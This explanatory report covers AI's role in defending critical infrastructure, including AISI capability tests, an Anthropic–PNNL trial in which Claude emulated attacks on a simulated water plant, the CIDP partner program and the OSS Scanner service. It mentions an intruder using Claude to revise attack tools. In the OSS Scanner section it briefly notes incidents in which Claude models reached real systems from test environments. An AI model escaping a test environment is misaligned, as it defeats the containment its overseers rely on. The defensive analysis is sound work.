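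Other conditions favored the model. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public would not get the same results, and a setup error gave it a head start. Because Zero Energy is an office network, the result covers only the layers above the gateway. An intruder trying to interfere with a water supply would still have to cross into the plant and understand its controls. The Cooling Tower result suggests that some models can do part of that work, but the two results can't simply be added together because they come from different models and networks.

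AI's cyber capabilities are improving fast enough to be a problem for utilities, whatever their exact level now. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Later models exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, the length would double two or three times between yearly maintenance shutdowns.

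### A defensive trial on a simulated water plant

Anthropic's published research on defending infrastructure is a joint project with the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), described in Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. The project used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025 to try to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders recreate a particular attack on a test network to see where their protections fail. They can then change the protections and rerun the attack to see whether the change worked.

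PNNL's researchers built software around Claude that turned plain-English instructions into a chain of actions on a network, and they supplied some ready-made tools. They then had Claude attack a physical and digital model of a water treatment plant. PNNL operates the model for the US government's cybersecurity agency. By PNNL's estimate, reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. When a supplied tool failed to get past a Windows security feature in one run, Claude noticed and switched to another known method.

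The three hours are promising because defenders working at that speed could test many more attacks in a year. But the comparison rests on the laboratory's own estimate of how long people would have taken, and Anthropic called the work a proof of concept. It did not report that the plant became harder to attack, or how many weaknesses the researchers found and fixed. The project also used a single simulated plant. *ICS-SimLab* warns that security tools developed on one simulation can be biased toward it, and real waterworks differ widely in age and equipment.

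The project did measure how quickly an attack can be recreated, but that speed also helps attackers. About six months later, the intruder in Monterrey used Claude in much the same way, having it revise attack tools after they failed. Defenders gain an advantage only if they use the time they save to change something in the plant, which still requires the vendor's approval and waiting for a shutdown.

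According to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC has argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is clear in industrial plants, where an attacker loses little when an AI agent's command goes wrong, but an operator cannot let an agent experiment on pumps that supply a city. Test plants remove some of that disadvantage because an agent can make its mistakes there. Besides PNNL's, there is Idaho National Laboratory's *Controls Laboratory*, which combines simulated office networks with real control hardware and lets analysts elsewhere in the country use it remotely. Researchers could repeat the PNNL trial there with a current model and record what the original left out, including how long it takes to turn a recreated attack into a protection that stops it.

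## How the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program works

According to Sabin, Anthropic supplies the CIDP's partner companies, which find and fix vulnerabilities in the systems of their customers, the infrastructure operators. An operator might receive a patched controller, a new firewall rule or advice on which equipment to replace.

### What Anthropic supplies

Sabin wrote that partners would get Anthropic's most powerful models, which in October 2026 included Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic otherwise gives direct access to that model only to vetted security teams, and neither Sabin nor Johnson reports whether CIDP partners have to pass the same vetting. At least three of the 11 partners could get a Mythos model through Project Glasswing before the CIDP existed. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners of that project, and Hitachi joined it in June, according to Constantin.

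Anthropic's engineers work on site, but Sabin describes them as a resource for the partner companies. They may spend their time in a security company's office, connecting Claude to its analysts' tools, and never visit a water plant. That would help the analysts work faster, but it would do less for a plant whose main problem is a forgotten modem that someone has to find in person.

The threat research helps partners decide what to do first. A partner with a list of 200 flaws at one utility can start with those in the kind of equipment that a known group attacks.

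Anthropic told Axios that several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities and to help their customers do the same. This makes the program's effect hard to measure, since a partner that repairs a system with Claude in November might have done so without the program.

### Why Anthropic works through other companies

The partners have customers and experience that Anthropic lacks. Constantin reports that Anthropic chose consultancies, security companies and equipment makers that operators already rely on. A utility that already lets a contractor into its control room does not have to decide whether to let an AI company in. Equipment makers can also change the software in their own controllers, which outsiders usually cannot do.

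Working through partners also leaves Anthropic with less vetting to do, because it can review a company once and that company's staff can then use the model for many customers. The operators get findings and repairs but no access to the model, which limits misuse in the same way as with Claude Security.

In June, Anthropic had planned to reach providers of essential infrastructure more directly, by expanding Project Glasswing further and giving priority to more of them. That approach suits a large power company with its own security team, whereas the CIDP suits an operator that has nobody to run a model.

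Rare equipment is another reason to pair a model with specialists. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, who pointed out that there may be only 12 of a particular system in the world. It is hard to develop a security product for so few machines, but Wieczorek thinks AI agents now make it practical to write protections for them. Someone who knows the machines still has to judge whether a protection will interfere with their operation.

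An operator's access depends on its contractors, so a small utility that cannot afford to hire any of the 11 companies may get nothing from their consulting work. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) covered a June panel, held before the program existed, where speakers warned that narrow control over the strongest models could leave operators exposed while attackers raced to use the same abilities. The CIDP widens access, but who benefits now depends partly on the partners' prices.

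Products could spread the benefit further than consulting does. Hitachi has said the program aims to combine Claude with products and services for the sectors involved, according to RYT9's Thai news report *Hitachi จับมือ Anthropic ยกระดับความปลอดภัยทางไซเบอร์ รับมือความเสี่ยงจาก AI*. If a manufacturer used Claude to fix the software in a widely used controller, every owner of that controller could install the patch, including those who had never hired a consultant.

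### The small start and the working groups

Anthropic wants to learn which methods are practical before it adds more providers. Caution makes sense because a bad change to a controller can cut off water, and Anthropic has a limited number of engineers to send. With fewer partners, it is also more likely to notice when unchecked findings pile up, as they did in Glasswing.

The program could reach many more plants than its number of partners suggests, because consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte have many clients. Both effective methods and mistakes could therefore spread quickly. The early lessons may also come mostly from operators that can pay a large consultancy, and a procedure that works for an electricity company with a spare control room might be useless to a town with one technician.

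Hitachi's promise to take part and share its OT expertise is the main public evidence about the working groups. The groups presumably exist to combine Anthropic's knowledge of what its models do well with equipment makers' knowledge of their systems, such as what happens to a substation when a controller restarts. Members could agree on the tests that an AI-written patch must pass, or warn each other about a flaw in a component that several of them use. Cooperation will have limits, because some partners compete and a manufacturer may not want to show its unpatched flaws to a rival.

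Anthropic set itself a 90-day deadline for publishing lessons from Glasswing, but Sabin and Johnson mention no such deadline for the CIDP. On the same schedule, the CIDP's first report would be due by January 6, 2027.

### An invented flaw in a pump controller

The controller, the companies, the utility and all the dates in this example are invented.

A manufacturer sells a controller that runs pumps at small waterworks. Each message that reaches the controller over the plant network begins with a number giving the message's length, but the controller never checks that number. If an attacker sends a message that gives a very large length, the controller copies in more data than it has room for, overwrites part of its own memory and stops working. The pump then stays on or off, as it was, so the tank either overflows or slowly empties.

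**Discovery.** A security company in the CIDP looks for flaws for its customer, the utility. It has a copy of the controller's firmware, the software stored on the device. An analyst asks Claude to examine the firmware, and Claude reports the missing check and a message that should cause the crash. The finding is not yet confirmed. Sabin confirms that partners will search their customers' systems for vulnerabilities, but does not say whether that includes firmware.

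The utility has to know that it owns this controller, or the analyst would have no reason to examine it. Robert Lee, the head of founding partner Dragos, argued in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that operators need a clear view of their industrial systems before they adopt AI. Dragos sells tools that provide this view, but the advice is sound here.

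**Confirmation.** A second analyst sends the message to a spare controller on a workbench, and the controller crashes. If another part of the firmware had rejected overlong messages, the finding would have been a false alarm. An engineer from the utility then works out what a crash would do at each pumping station, and finds that one station has no other way to stop its pump. Anthropic has published how often people confirm its models' findings, but those figures come from open-source software. The rate for firmware could be quite different, because analysts often have to work without the source code.

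**The vendor's fix.** The security company reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer, and the two agree on a date for publishing the details. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Claude could draft the missing check in minutes, but the manufacturer still has to review it, build it into new firmware and promise to support the result. This step is easiest when the manufacturer belongs to the CIDP, as some equipment makers do. If it doesn't, the security company can report the flaw but cannot make the manufacturer hurry. Sabin and Johnson do not report what partners have agreed to do in that case.

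**Testing.** The manufacturer tries the new firmware on its own equipment. The security company then loads it onto the spare controller with a copy of the utility's pump program. Its staff check that the pump starts and stops at the right levels and that the operator's screen shows the right readings. They also make sure they can restore the old version if the new one fails.

A workbench cannot reproduce a whole plant, and Sabin singled out this step. It was unclear at the launch how partners would test and install fixes without disrupting a utility. The simulated water plant from Anthropic's 2025 trial would be a safe place to test them, but that trial did not cover patches.

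**Installation.** The utility chooses to install the firmware during its next maintenance shutdown, four months away. A technician updates one station while a colleague runs the pump by hand. They watch the station for a week before updating the others.

The four months are risky because the manufacturer has already sent the new firmware to all its customers. Security experts told Alspach that attackers can use AI to study a patch for clues about the flaw it fixes. Wieczorek estimated that preparing an attack on a single target costs about $3 and takes about three minutes. On the day the patch comes out, the security company therefore adds a firewall rule that blocks overlong messages.

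Faster discovery helps little in such a case. Suppose that finding the flaw takes 1 day with Claude and would have taken 10 without it, and that confirmation takes 5 days, the vendor's fix 40, testing 15 and the wait for the shutdown 120. Claude then cuts the total from 190 days to 181, or by less than 5%. The numbers will differ in real cases, but faster discovery can save little time wherever the plant spends most of it waiting. The firewall rule protects the pumps four months before the patch does, so partners may do more good by using Claude to write and check such rules than to find flaws sooner.

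The pumping station with no backup needs a different fix, such as a float switch wired to the pump's power supply that cuts the power when the tank is full, whatever the controller does. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have argued for more than a decade for redesigning infrastructure in this way, so that its critical functions are less exposed to attack over a network. A model could help an engineer find stations that lack a switch, but an electrician would have to install one.

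### The program for state and local governments

Many American water systems belong to a city or to a special district, a local body with a single job, such as supplying water. Anthropic can reach them without a partner through the program it opened in June 2026 for state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic committed up to $15 million in usage credits, and that smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each. Anthropic said it might add places for large local bodies, including special districts that support power, water, transit and ports. Participants join in groups and receive weekly training and support from Anthropic's technical staff, along with written procedures for common defensive tasks. California and Texas were among the first to join.

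If every participant received $100,000, the credits would cover 150 participants. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then recruiting a group of at least 100 members. The United States has tens of thousands of local governments, so most will need help from elsewhere. Their need is also growing because, as StateScoop notes, the Trump administration had canceled federal cybersecurity funding and programs that states and towns relied on.

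The program does not seem to have offered Mythos, despite GovTech's headline. StateScoop lists publicly available products, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Security, and reports that Anthropic distinguished the program from Project Glasswing. Participants therefore started with weaker models than the CIDP's partners would get four months later. The weaker models may be enough at first for a town that has never scanned its code.

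Anthropic's main evidence that the approach works is that one state's security team found more than 40 vulnerabilities in its systems within hours. Anthropic did not name the state, and StateScoop does not report how many of the flaws were serious or how many the state fixed. Texas Cyber Command's chief, TJ White, was more cautious, saying that much about AI's effect on cybersecurity remained uncertain.

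Anthropic's October figure of more than half of US states means at least 26, compared with the two that StateScoop named in June. But a state can count toward this total when a single department scans its own websites, which does nothing to protect the pumps in the state's towns. The number of special districts in the program would better measure the program's value to infrastructure.

Governments that use up their credits can continue at a discount. In July, the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) announced that state departments, cities and counties could buy Claude at half price, and cities and counties would also get free training and technical help. On October 27, Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) extended a 40% discount to governments at every level, with no minimum purchase,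 under an agreement with the federal agency that handles much of the government's purchasing. Anthropic said about 500 federal, state and local bodies were using Claude, but that figure covers all kinds of work and doesn't measure how many are looking for security flaws.

The credits therefore help Anthropic find paying customers as well as helping governments defend themselves. A half-price subscription that helps find real flaws is still useful, but it covers only the use of Claude. The town has to pay separately for a new controller or the technician's overtime.

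### Who pays, and who tests the fixes

Governments can now look up what Claude will cost them. The October discount is for governments, and most of the CIDP's partners are private companies, so it does not show whether partners get the models free or who pays for their computing. Johnson says Anthropic and OpenAI have provided technology "free of charge" for defense, but that remark is about their earlier programs.

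Computing may cost less than on-site engineering and shutdowns. At Anthropic's April price for Mythos Preview, a scan that read 10 million tokens and wrote 1 million would cost $375, and the next Mythos model cost less than half as much per token. Repeated scans of a large system would cost far more, but a week of an engineer's time at a plant is also expensive, and so is a shutdown. If a poor utility has to pay for the engineer and the shutdown, free access to the model will not persuade it to take part.

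Before launching the CIDP, Anthropic signed an open letter with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others that called for giving infrastructure operators advanced AI and fixing dangerous flaws faster. IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) noted on September 1 that the letter contained no financial commitments. The CIDP goes further because Anthropic is providing staff and models, but the launch reports give no dollar amount for it either.

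Safe testing would take more than money. The experts in Alspach's article, published four weeks after the launch, want the operators of industrial equipment to have a central part in deciding how AI is used on it, because operators understand what happens when a physical process stops. Wieczorek described trust and responsibility as human matters that AI will not settle. Before anyone touches a controller, a utility would be wise to get written agreement on who is responsible, and who pays for the damage, if a patch that Claude wrote and a consultant approved floods a pumping station.

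Anthropic had already conceded much of this when it wrote that AI cannot fix some of the things that make infrastructure hard to defend. That is accurate, and it makes the program's aims more believable. It also means that the CIDP's success depends heavily on work Anthropic does not control. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who used to work at the US government's cybersecurity agency, told Alspach that many attacks on industrial systems need nothing especially new. A utility with enough staff can change weak passwords and close exposed connections without a frontier model.

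Some of that work may need public money or new rules. On November 17 the OT Cyber Coalition, a US industrial security group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include strengthening basic security and making it easier to use AI defenses in industrial plants. The coalition also wants US policy on AI security to put more weight on keeping services running. A flaw that the CIDP's partners had not yet found would do less harm to a utility that could run its water supply by hand for two days while staff rebuilt a controller.

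## The eleven founding partners

Four of the 11 companies that will bring the CIDP to operators are consultancies: Deloitte, PwC, Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products to many kinds of organizations. Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber specialize in protecting OT, and Hitachi and Rockwell Automation make industrial equipment. Sabin, Johnson and Constantin name the same 11.

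Little is public about what most of the partners will do. Only Hitachi and Nozomi Networks appear to have published statements about the program, and the launch articles by Sabin and Johnson don't quote anyone from the partners.

| Partner | Type | Other security work with Anthropic | Own statement on the CIDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Consultancy | Sells a security product that runs on Claude; evaluates Anthropic's models | None known |
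| Booz Allen Hamilton | Consultancy | None reported at the launch | None known |
| Deloitte | Consultancy | None reported at the launch | None known |
| PwC | Consultancy | None reported at the launch | None known |
| CrowdStrike | General security company | Glasswing launch partner | None known |
| Palo Alto Networks | General security company | Glasswing launch partner | None known |
| Dragos | OT security specialist | Glasswing member | None known |
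| Nozomi Networks | OT security specialist | Glasswing member | Will use its OT experience to help operators use AI safely and effectively |
| Insane Cyber | OT security specialist | None reported at the launch | None known |
| Hitachi | Equipment maker | Strategic partner; Glasswing member | Will join working groups and share OT expertise |
| Rockwell Automation | Equipment maker | Glasswing member | None known |

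At least six of the 11 have been members of Project Glasswing. There may be more, because Anthropic did not name the organizations it added in June.

### What each kind of company can reach

If a common pump controller still accepts the password printed in its manual, the manufacturer can change the product so that it won't run until someone sets a new one. The change reaches every customer who installs the update, including those no consultant visits. Hitachi and Rockwell Automation can make this change to their own equipment, but not to controllers made by Siemens or Schneider Electric, two large manufacturers that are not founding partners.

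Dragos and Nozomi Networks can help find the plants that have such a controller. They sell sensors that read a copy of the traffic on a plant's network. Many older industrial protocols do not encrypt their messages, so a sensor can identify the controllers and the computers that send them commands. It can raise an alarm when a laptop that has never controlled a pump sends one a stop command. A utility with no complete list of its equipment may find the sensor's list of devices as useful as the alarms. But the sensors cover only networks where a customer has installed them, and someone else still has to change the password. Insane Cyber, the least known of the OT specialists, sells tools and services for finding intruders in industrial systems.

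Nozomi Networks has trained its own AI since 2013 on data from thousands of industrial and connected-device environments, according to *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security* (Tarre, 2026). Data from real plants could help with the weakness on specialized equipment that Schneier and Lie suspected in Mythos Preview, but it would also show an attacker how a plant works. Operators therefore have good reason to ask whether their data will go to Anthropic.

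CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks mainly protect the office network, where the Monterrey intruder started. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors individual computers for signs of an attack, and Palo Alto Networks makes firewalls. Both companies can send new protections to many customers within a day, without stopping a pump. But a faulty update can spread just as quickly. In July 2024, one from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Control-room screens often run on Windows, so a utility may want to test each update on a spare machine first.

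Consultancies can send people to a pumping station to find a forgotten modem, change the password and train the staff, whichever company made the equipment. But they have to start again at each plant, and the operator pays for the hours.

Some partners already combine these strengths. Channel Post MEA's *Nozomi Networks offers heightened cybersecurity without compromise* describes an earlier program in which Nozomi Networks trained companies that respond to break-ins, including Accenture's security business, and shared threat intelligence with them. Accenture's staff could then use the sensors' records to trace an intruder's path through a plant. This cooperation happened without Anthropic, so the CIDP will need to add something to it, such as a model that reads the records faster.

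### Hitachi

Hitachi has published more about its work with Anthropic than any other partner has. It makes equipment for energy and rail systems, employs about 290,000 people and has customers in more than 190 countries. Hitachi (2026) announced a strategic partnership with Anthropic on May 19, almost five months before the CIDP. It planned to use Claude throughout its business and to train about 100,000 employees to use AI in their daily work.

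Under the agreement, Hitachi's Cyber Center of Excellence, a group of security experts, would work with Anthropic on detecting and responding to attacks in finance, transportation and electricity supply. Hitachi also planned to build Claude into HMAX, a set of AI products for infrastructure companies, so that technicians could ask about equipment in ordinary language. A new center across North America, Europe and Asia would start with about 100 experts from both companies and could grow to 300. Hitachi had therefore arranged to work with Anthropic's specialists before the CIDP offered on-site engineers.

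In early June, Hitachi joined Project Glasswing to look for vulnerabilities in the software it builds and maintains for infrastructure, including energy systems (Hitachi, 2026). On July 28, it reported that it had tried Mythos Preview in more than 100 use cases and found potentially severe vulnerabilities that its existing security tools had missed (Hitachi, 2026).

The largest reported time saving was in threat modeling, or working out how someone could attack a system and which parts need protection. For software with millions of lines of code, work that had taken specialists and developers several weeks took a few hours with Mythos Preview. The model also wrote code to demonstrate each suspected flaw, so Hitachi could test it during the scan. Hitachi said this made its findings more accurate and greatly reduced the checking its developers had to do. This is encouraging because checking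 had delayed Glasswing.

Hitachi did not publish how many vulnerabilities it confirmed or fixed, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer its products became. Its estimate of time saved covers analysis, not repairs. Hiroaki Koiwa, head of the Cyber Center of Excellence, said that human expertise remained essential for final assessments and decisions about risk. That seems right for a power system, where an engineer has to judge what a flaw could do to the equipment.

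Hitachi (2026) announced in October that it was joining the CIDP as a founding partner. It could use its July work to tell the other members of the working groups which kinds of findings survived testing on infrastructure software and how often the model's demonstration code was wrong. Even rough figures would add to Anthropic's, which cover open-source projects.

Hitachi is also working with Anthropic's competitors. On June 10, Hitachi (2026) expanded its alliance with Google Cloud. The two companies planned to add Google's Gemini Enterprise to HMAX and help customers defend against AI-driven attacks. A week later, Hitachi (2026) announced plans to use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to modernize old software, starting with financial institutions. It also planned to get OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for approved defenders.

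The OpenAI announcement came five days after the US government's order led Anthropic to cut off Mythos 5. Hitachi presented the plan as part of OpenAI's effort to strengthen cyber defenses in Japan, and such agreements usually take longer than five days to negotiate. Still, a Japanese company that can use models from several developers is less exposed to an order against one of them. But Google and OpenAI are American too, so a broader order could cut off all three developers.

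### From their own products to customers' plants

Dragos, which specializes in operational technology (OT) security, said it would start its work in Project Glasswing by using Mythos Preview to look for unknown vulnerabilities in its own products. It would contribute the findings to Anthropic's combined reporting and share what it learned about AI for OT security with other defenders. The company called the model a new tool for its established research and "not a substitute for it". Dragos noted that most AI tools for finding flaws had been developed around ordinary office and internet software, and it wanted to see how frontier models performed on the kinds of software that run plants.

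When Nozomi Networks joined in July, it similarly promised to use the models to look for OT and connected-device vulnerabilities in its own platform, contribute to Anthropic's research and share its findings with the wider security community. Baystreet.ca's *Rockwell Joins Project Glasswing* reports that Rockwell Automation also joined.

A security company has good reason to check itself first, because its sensors connect to many customers' plants, and an attacker who found a flaw in the sensors might be able to use it against every plant. Anthropic's September threat report had already described attackers using Claude to search for flaws in security products.

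The CIDP extends the work to customers' systems, where a partner will often find flaws in equipment it did not make. Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation both belong to the program, so if Nozomi finds a flaw in a Rockwell controller, the two companies may already know whom to call. If the flaw is in a Siemens controller, Nozomi has to use the ordinary process for reporting vulnerabilities. The choice of partners could therefore affect which flaws get fixed first, even if the most dangerous ones are in other companies' products.

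Nozomi Networks says its part in the CIDP is to help operators use AI "safely and effectively". That could include using Claude to look for flaws and advising a utility not to let an AI agent send commands to its pumps. A company that monitors network traffic can also check whether an agent stays within its limits, because the agent's commands would appear there.

### What the partners have to sell

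The partners sell products and services to the operators they will help. A consultancy earns more when a project takes longer, a security company when a customer buys another subscription, and an equipment maker when a customer replaces old machines. A long list of vulnerabilities could bring all of them business. Operators often need these things, so advice to buy them can be profitable and correct, but a utility with little money will want to know whether a free change of settings would work as well.

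Rockwell Automation sells both security risk assessments and industrial equipment. In August, it publicized an assessment for an industrial customer, Indinvest LT (Rockwell Automation, 2026). A manufacturer knows its own controllers well and can identify risks that an outsider might miss, but if it recommends replacing a controller, it may also sell the replacement. An operator could ask a company that sells no controllers to review an expensive recommendation.

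On September 21, shortly before the launch, Dragos (2026) announced that it was buying runZero, whose tools find the devices on a network, and NetRise, whose tools analyze the software inside devices. Dragos now also sells tools for finding exposed equipment and fixing devices. The CIDP is meant to speed up much the same tasks, so Claude could make Dragos' products more valuable and its customers safer.

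When Glasswing launched, CrowdStrike's executives both warned about AI-enabled attacks and promoted security products. Elia Zaitsev, the chief technology officer, told Cyber Daily that AI had cut the time between when a flaw is discovered and when an attacker uses it from months to minutes. "If you want to deploy AI, you need security," he added. IT Brief UK reports that CrowdStrike assessed the security implications of Mythos Preview before the launch and supplied data from its Falcon products.

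Anthropic gains customers too. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* argued in June that Glasswing tied major institutions to Anthropic's models and tools, which would help the company when it sold shares to the public. The CIDP could have a similar effect, because a security company that has built Claude into its analysts' tools would have to retest them if it switched to another model.

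Hitachi's agreements with Google Cloud and OpenAI suggest that the tie is looser than ERP Today feared, at least for a large company. Rockwell Automation also has an alternative. On December 3, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated an AI agent that writes controller programs and runs on a computer inside the plant, without an internet connection. The agent uses a version of Nemotron, an open model from NVIDIA, that Rockwell Automation adapted for the purpose. Separate software limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

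Such a system suits a plant that does not want to send its data or control programs to an outside company. Claude normally runs on Anthropic's or a cloud provider's servers, so a plant using it would have to send out at least some of this information. The demonstration covered writing programs and did not test whether the model could find flaws. A partner might reasonably use Claude to examine product software in its own office and a local model for work beside the machines.

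### Accenture as partner and evaluator

Beyond selling to operators, Accenture also has a conflict of interest because it sells Cyber.AI, a security product that runs on Claude. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Accenture had used the product on 1,600 of its own applications by March, and scans that used to take three to five days now took less than an hour.

On September 18, Accenture also agreed to evaluate frontier AI independently, as part of a commitment by Anthropic to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page gives the expected investment as at least $1 billion over five years. It is unclear whether that is the amount for each company or their combined total. Three weeks later, Accenture became a founding partner of the CIDP.

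Accenture is supposed to judge Anthropic's models impartially while it earns money from products and services that use them. If its evaluators found that Claude often missed dangerous flaws or behaved unsafely, the finding could hurt sales in Accenture's security business. This conflict of interest does not show that Accenture's evaluations are biased, and evaluators with access inside Anthropic can see things that a fully independent outsider would not.

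Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, because an auditor who depends on consulting fees may hesitate to report bad news. Deloitte and PwC, two other founding partners, have long worked under these rules. For a similar reason, Accenture's evaluations would be easier to trust if it kept the evaluators' pay and management separate from its Claude business and published findings that Anthropic disliked.

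The agreement covers AI models, and there is no sign that Accenture will also judge whether the CIDP works. Someone without a stake in the program would be better placed to do that. They would need to know how many flaws Claude found and how many the partners fixed in working plants, and most of that information belongs to the partners and their customers.

### No operator among the founders

The list includes no water company, power company, transport operator or public body. Some operators can work with Anthropic through Project Glasswing or the program for state and local governments, but Sabin describes operators in the CIDP as the partners' customers.

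This could affect what the working groups decide. A manufacturer might consider a patch ready once it has passed every bench test. A utility would also want to know whether its only technician could remove the patch at three in the morning, and whether the town could keep its water running in the meantime. Hitachi and the consultancies know many operators and can pass on such concerns, but they would not have to deal with the consequences themselves. Anthropic could invite a few utilities, including small ones, into the working groups without making them partners.

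Public bodies also have experience to offer, and Anthropic already works with some of them on other projects. On the day it launched the CIDP, it committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is not a founding partner, although its researchers used Claude on plant equipment in the 2025 water-plant trial.

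## How OSS Scanner checks open-source code

Open-source maintainers can apply to OSS Scanner directly, whereas operators benefit from the CIDP through one of the partner companies. Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Mythos, search the code of accepted projects for vulnerabilities from time to time, and the maintainers get the results by email. Nobody at Anthropic checks these reports first, so they arrive sooner than the company's ordinary reports, but some will be wrong.

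### Which projects qualify

Anthropic uses criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. The two main considerations Anthropic lists are whether attackers can reach the code remotely and how many people and other projects rely on it. An image decoder could meet both criteria, since anyone can send a stranger a picture and many apps share the same decoder.

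Anthropic also considers a project's age, license, usage figures and how often its developers update it. Another factor is the project's criticality score, a number from 0 to 1 that the Open Source Security Foundation uses to estimate its importance. Anthropic usually turns down forks, which are copies of a project that other developers develop separately. Popularity figures can miss a small library used inside other software, so maintainers can add a sentence explaining why their project matters to security.

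Two days after the launch, the public list held nine projects, according to KIberblick's German article *OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage* (2026). They included Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network; Homebrew, which installs programs on Macs; and NSS, the encryption library in Firefox.

### Enrollment and scanning

Only a core maintainer, one of the people who run a project, can enroll it. The maintainer submits a pull request, the usual way to propose a change on the code-hosting site GitHub, to the repository where Anthropic keeps its list of projects. The request must include a short file with the location of the project's code and a contact address, and a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for installing everything the project depends on and building the program in a fresh environment.

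Anthropic then checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. An impostor who enrolled a project would receive descriptions and working demonstrations of its unpatched flaws. But the check cannot detect a maintainer's bad intentions. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software that many Linux systems include. The person who planted it had spent about two years earning a maintainer's role and would probably have passed the check.

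With a working build, the models can run the program as well as read its code. To test a suspected flaw, a model can write an input that should trigger it and run the program on that input. The scan has no internet access, which is a sensible precaution given the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems from test environments. The Dockerfile therefore has to install everything beforehand.

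Pogorelec reports that maintainers can give the models written guidance. The guidance can name the parts of the project to test and the inputs an attacker might control, explain how the maintainers rate severity, and describe the patches they want. Later scans look for flaws in new code and for flaws that earlier scans missed. Rescanning unchanged code can be worthwhile because a language model does not follow the same line of investigation every time.

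### What a report contains

Each report explains the suspected flaw and includes a reproducer, a demonstration that triggers it. The models also propose a patch when they can. Where possible, they use bisection to find the change that introduced the flaw. They test a version halfway through the project's history for the flaw, then repeat the process on the half that must contain the change. For a history of 1,000 changes, this takes about 10 tests. The maintainers then know which released versions need the patch.

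AI agents check the findings before Anthropic sends them, and the reproducer lets a maintainer check them again quickly. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, who had received unreviewed reports from Anthropic, as saying that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer".

A reproducer can show that a program crashes, but whether the crash matters depends on the project's threat model, meaning its assumptions about who might attack the program and what they control. Suppose a program crashes when it reads a damaged settings file. This is an ordinary bug if only the program's owner can change the file, but if the program accepts settings files from strangers, an attacker could use the bug to shut it down. The faulty code may be identical in both cases, so an AI model can easily get the severity wrong without information about how people use the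 program.

Anthropic acknowledges maintainers' complaints that some reports overstated a flaw's severity or misread the project's threat model. The written guidance should help with both problems, but only for projects whose maintainers take the time to write it.

### Publication, pausing and leaving

Maintainers have no deadline for handling unreviewed reports. If a person at Anthropic later confirms a finding, a 90-day period before publication may begin when Anthropic tells the maintainer. This seems fair because a deadline on unreviewed reports would force volunteers to rush to investigate false alarms.

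Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter disclosure deadlines for human-reviewed reports made from January 1, 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch is released before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

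The new policy does not mention OSS Scanner. If a maintainer gets an unreviewed report in December 2026 and Anthropic confirms it in February 2027, the policy does not make clear whether the maintainer then has 90 days or 30. Anthropic could clarify this with one sentence on the service's page. Even with 30 days, the maintainer would have had the report for about two months before that period began.

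A maintainer can pause the reports by changing one setting in the project's file, or end the project's participation by deleting its folder from the list. Either change requires a pull request, after which the project goes back to receiving only reviewed reports. Anthropic can also withdraw a project's admission at any time.

### How the service differs from Claude Security

Anthropic sells Claude Security to companies for checking their own code. Customers choose what to scan and when, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes the product as also monitoring code continuously and tracking each finding until someone fixes it.

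Maintainers who use OSS Scanner have less control over timing, because Anthropic runs the scans and decides how often to repeat them. The table compares the two services with the reviewed reports that Anthropic sends to open-source projects, enrolled or not.

| Route | Who receives findings | Who starts the scan | Who first checks the findings by hand | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
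| Reviewed reports | Projects in which Anthropic has found flaws | Anthropic | Anthropic's reviewers | Free |
| OSS Scanner | Enrolled open-source projects | Anthropic | The project's maintainers | Free |
| Claude Security | Business customers, for their own code | The customer | The customer's staff | The usual rate for using Claude |

### Why Anthropic skips the human check

Anthropic's reviewers checked about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidate findings from six months of scanning. At that rate, checking the other 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new. Some of the unchecked findings are presumably serious flaws that attackers with similar models could also discover in that time.

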